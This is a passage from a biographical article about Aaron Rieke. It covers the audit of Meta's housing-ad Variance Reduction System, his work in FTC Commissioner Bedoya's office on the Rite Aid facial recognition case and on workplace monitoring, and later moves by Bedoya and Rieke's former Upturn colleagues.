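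The settlement required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people seeing a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, and raises or lowers Meta's bids to make the two groups more alike. If men account for 50 percent of ad views among eligible users but only 40 percent of a particular ad's views, that ad has a variance of 10 percent. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that, by the end of the year, variance had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of housing ads by sex and for 81.0 percent by race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes. The consulting firm Guidehouse had issued five compliance reports by December 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case.

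Guidehouse checks figures that Meta supplies and does not run its own ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which Korolova co-wrote, tested the system with ads, adapting the paired-ad method from the 2019 study. The researchers bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which turned the system on for that ad. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance by race was over 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the results of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been.

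But ads with the system on reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02 percent more for each person reached. In some tests, both Black and white users, or both men and women, saw less of the ad. The settlement allows this because its targets don't stop total views from falling. The targets also count views rather than people. As Imana and colleagues pointed out, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

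The 2025 team's result on job ads is the most relevant to Rieke's work. In 2022 Meta's civil rights chief, Roy Austin Jr., said the new system would also cover employment and credit ads, according to ProPublica, although the settlement did not require this. The team tested this with a hair product ad that Facebook tended to show to Black women. The ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black with no label, 43 or 44 percent when it was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when it was labelled as employment or credit. This test used a single ad, run on three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less for employment and credit ads, which Meta covered voluntarily, than for housing ads, where a court supervised it.

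That supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, when the settlement's four-year term ran out. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but unless the parties extended the agreement, the company no longer has to meet its targets for housing ads and can choose whether to keep the system running, as it always could for job ads.

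## Chief of staff at the Federal Trade Commission, and after

Rieke returned to the FTC in 2022 to work in the office of Alvaro Bedoya, one of its five commissioners. Bedoya had founded the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, and before that was chief counsel to Senator Al Franken. Bedoya's arrival in May 2022 gave the Democrats a majority on the commission, and his term was due to end on 25 September 2026, according to the IAPP.

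### The appointment and the two jobs

Bedoya announced Rieke as chief of staff and attorney-advisor along with three other lawyers. Danielle Estrada, who would advise on consumer protection, came from the privacy division where Rieke had once worked. Max Miller had spent seven years enforcing antitrust and consumer law for Iowa's attorney general, and Catherine Sanchez had worked on mergers at the FTC since 2007. Both would advise on competition. Rieke was the only one of the four who came from an advocacy organisation. Bedoya said Rieke's qualifications included algorithmic audits and published research in both computer science and policy.

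Bedoya said the team had more than 35 years of civil law enforcement experience. Based on the dates in the announcement, the other three members had about 31 of those years, which would leave roughly four for Rieke's first period at the agency.

Rieke had probably started by mid-June 2022. Bedoya's calendar, which the FTC has released with redactions, lists a video call under Rieke's name in the week ending 18 June.

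The commissioners vote on cases that the agency's bureaus investigate, and their attorney-advisors help them decide how to vote. Bedoya's calendar for one week in June 2024, also released by the FTC, shows two and a half hours set aside for reading on Tuesday morning, a weekly meeting with Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, and a half-hour call with Rieke at nine on Friday.

Rieke's work also involved a dispute over Meta. In early May 2023 the FTC proposed new restrictions on the company, which had paid a $5 billion fine in a privacy settlement four years earlier. In a separate statement, Bedoya asked whether the changes were closely enough connected to the original order and to the violations the agency now alleged. The statement angered people who had expected him to back the agency without reservation, according to Truth on the Market's *Antitrust at the Agencies Roundup* (2023),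 a commentary that shared his doubts.

Some of them wrote to Rieke. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Institute, which had lobbied for Bedoya's nomination, complained that Facebook and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board were quoting the statement against the FTC. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy asked Rieke and Estrada for a meeting on behalf of four advocacy groups. She understood that Bedoya could not meet them but thought his staff might be able to. Rieke turned her down the next day. He wrote that the case was now before the commission for decision and that the rules against outside contact covered anyone expected to take part in deciding it, "which includes Attorney Advisors".

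Two of the four groups, Kopp's own and U.S. PIRG, had campaigned on lead generation in 2015, as Rieke had. He now received such requests instead of making them. When an Intercept reporter asked whether Bedoya had met anyone working for Facebook before issuing the statement, Rieke answered that Bedoya had not discussed the matter with anyone outside the agency. He gave no opinion of his own on Meta in either reply, although he had studied its advertising system for several years. The exchanges are public because Bedoya put them in the case file under an FTC rule on outside messages about a pending case.

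### The Rite Aid case

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it filed and settled in December 2023, was closer to Rieke's earlier subjects. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. With two contractors, the company built a database of people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. It collected tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The software compared shoppers' faces with the pictures and alerted employees to any matches.

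According to the complaint, thousands of the matches were wrong. The system sometimes matched a customer with someone added to the database because of an incident thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores around the country. Employees acting on these alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the technology and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

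The FTC's main criticism was that Rite Aid had hardly checked whether the system worked. Rite Aid had not asked either vendor if anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and it did not track false matches afterwards. A later version let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid required them to do so but did not enforce this.

False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. This comparison infers race from place, a weakness that Rieke and his co-authors had also faced in their Facebook tests. Stores in different areas could also have had different cameras or different numbers of pictures in the database. But the FTC did not need to prove a racial gap, because it brought the case under the ban on unfair practices. That ban applies when a practice causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do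 not outweigh.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell others who held them to delete them too. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to notify people when it added them to a database and when it acted against them because of a match. It would also have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

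Bedoya joined the 3–0 vote and explained it two months later in an interview, Hendrix's *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future* (2024). He argued that the law on unfair practices had always covered harm from algorithms and that this was the first case in which the commission made that clear. In one of his examples, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they later described as showing a white woman with blonde hair.

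He was most enthusiastic about the testing Rite Aid would have to do if it used the technology again. The company would have to test the system before using it and every year afterwards, and check for bias by race, sex and age, both separately and in combination. Testing combinations can reveal bias that separate tests miss. Suppose a system wrongly flags 4 percent of Black women and white men, but only 2 percent of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 3 percent for women, men, Black customers and white customers. Separate tests by race and sex would show no difference, even though Black women would be twice as likely as Black men to be wrongly flagged.

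Bedoya wanted other companies to treat the order as a model, partly because the FTC could not investigate all of them. Its funding per resident was a fraction of what other rich countries spent on similar agencies. But the case is a limited precedent because Rite Aid settled and no judge decided whether Bedoya's reading of the law was right. The company said it disagreed with the allegations but was pleased to reach an agreement, according to Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, an Associated Press story.

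The FTC named five lawyers from its Bureau of Consumer Protection as the principal attorneys on the case. Rieke was not one of them, as would be expected for someone in a commissioner's office. Any advice he gave Bedoya about the vote is not public.

### A speech on automated management

On 17 November 2024, Bedoya gave a speech at New York University about software that monitors and manages workers. Its title, *Life in Hawtch-Hawtch*, comes from a Dr. Seuss story about a town where everyone ends up watching a bee or watching the watchers. Bedoya said that the opinions in the speech were his and not his staff's, but he thanked Rieke and four other staff members for helping to prepare it, which is evidence that Rieke worked on the subject.

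Bedoya applied each of the three parts of the unfairness test to a different kind of work. His example of injury was warehouse work. Safety regulators in Washington state had found a "direct connection" between Amazon's system of monitoring and disciplining employees and muscle and joint injuries at two of its sites.

Bedoya used ride-hailing drivers as his example of harm that people cannot avoid. Mohamed Mohamed, a New York driver with 21,000 trips and a five-star rating, was repeatedly locked out of both apps he used. On a day when Bloomberg reporters followed him, he could not take fares for three of his five hours on the road. He could not predict when a lockout would start or end. Bedoya conceded that drivers could avoid the problem by changing jobs, but he did not think it was reasonable to expect them to.

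The third part of the test weighs the harm against the benefits, and Bedoya questioned whether some of the software worked at all. Half of call-centre workers in one survey said their employers monitored the emotion in their voices. Ylonda Sherrod, a highly rated call-centre worker from Mississippi, found that the software made many errors transcribing her accent, and she worried that she could lose her job because of them. Bedoya cited research suggesting that such systems perform differently depending on a speaker's sex, age, disability or regional origin. In 2018, Rieke and Bogen had raised a similar concern about scored video interviews, although that does not show who put the point into the speech.

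There is evidence on the other side, some of it in Bedoya's footnotes. Ten large call centres using one emotion-analysis product reported a 13 percent rise in customer satisfaction and shorter calls. One worker preferred the software's scores because they covered all her calls, while a manager had graded only one or two a week. Bedoya expected companies to cite benefits like these in their defence, and said only that it was "more than plausible" that some of the practices were legally unfair.

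Another difficulty is that the statute protects "consumers", and it isn't obvious that an employee is a consumer of the software an employer uses. Bedoya cited a lecture in which Benjamin Wiseman, the head of the FTC's privacy division, argued that people do not lose their rights as consumers when they enter a factory. He also pointed out that every state has its own law against unfair practices, so state officials could bring cases too. But such cases are slow, and he asked Congress and the states for workplace privacy laws with firmer rules. According to a survey he cited, two in three Americans already worked under some kind of electronic monitoring.

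### The end of Bedoya's office

President Trump fired Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the commission's other Democrat, in March 2025. According to their dismissal letters, their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. Both commissioners sued. Bedoya resigned in June to look for other work, and the court dismissed his claims as moot, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In July he became a senior adviser to the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group (*Former FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya Joins Economic Liberties as Senior Advisor*, 2025).

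Slaughter continued the case and lost in the Supreme Court, which ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that presidents may remove FTC commissioners at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

It is not clear whether Rieke was still in the office when Trump fired Bedoya. Upturn still describes him as Bedoya's chief of staff, a job that no longer exists. No reliable source was found for a later post.

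### Upturn and Rieke's collaborators

Amber Akemi Piatt became managing director of Upturn in May 2023, about a year after Rieke left, according to the page *Amber Akemi Piatt* on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. Piatt had previously run a programme on health and punishment at Human Impact Partners.

Harlan Yu stayed at Upturn longer than Rieke, and in October 2025 it announced that he would step down the following June, after nearly 15 years in charge. By then its research had spread well beyond the subjects Rieke had worked on, to tenant screening and states' automated decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Yu is now on the board of a communications nonprofit, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *Harlan Yu*.

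His successor, the sociologist Tina M. Park, started on 11 May 2026, according to Upturn (2026). Park had led work at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, on how AI developers can involve the public in their decisions. More recently, she had researched the insurance industry's influence on AI with the Center for Democracy and Technology, where Rieke had once been a fellow.

David Robinson and Miranda Bogen both went on to work at technology companies. Robinson has worked on policy planning and safety at OpenAI since May 2023 and was previously faculty director of Apple's internal university. These details come from The Org's *David Robinson*, which is not a strong source. Bogen worked on responsible AI at Meta, whose advertising system she and Rieke had tested, then became director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology.
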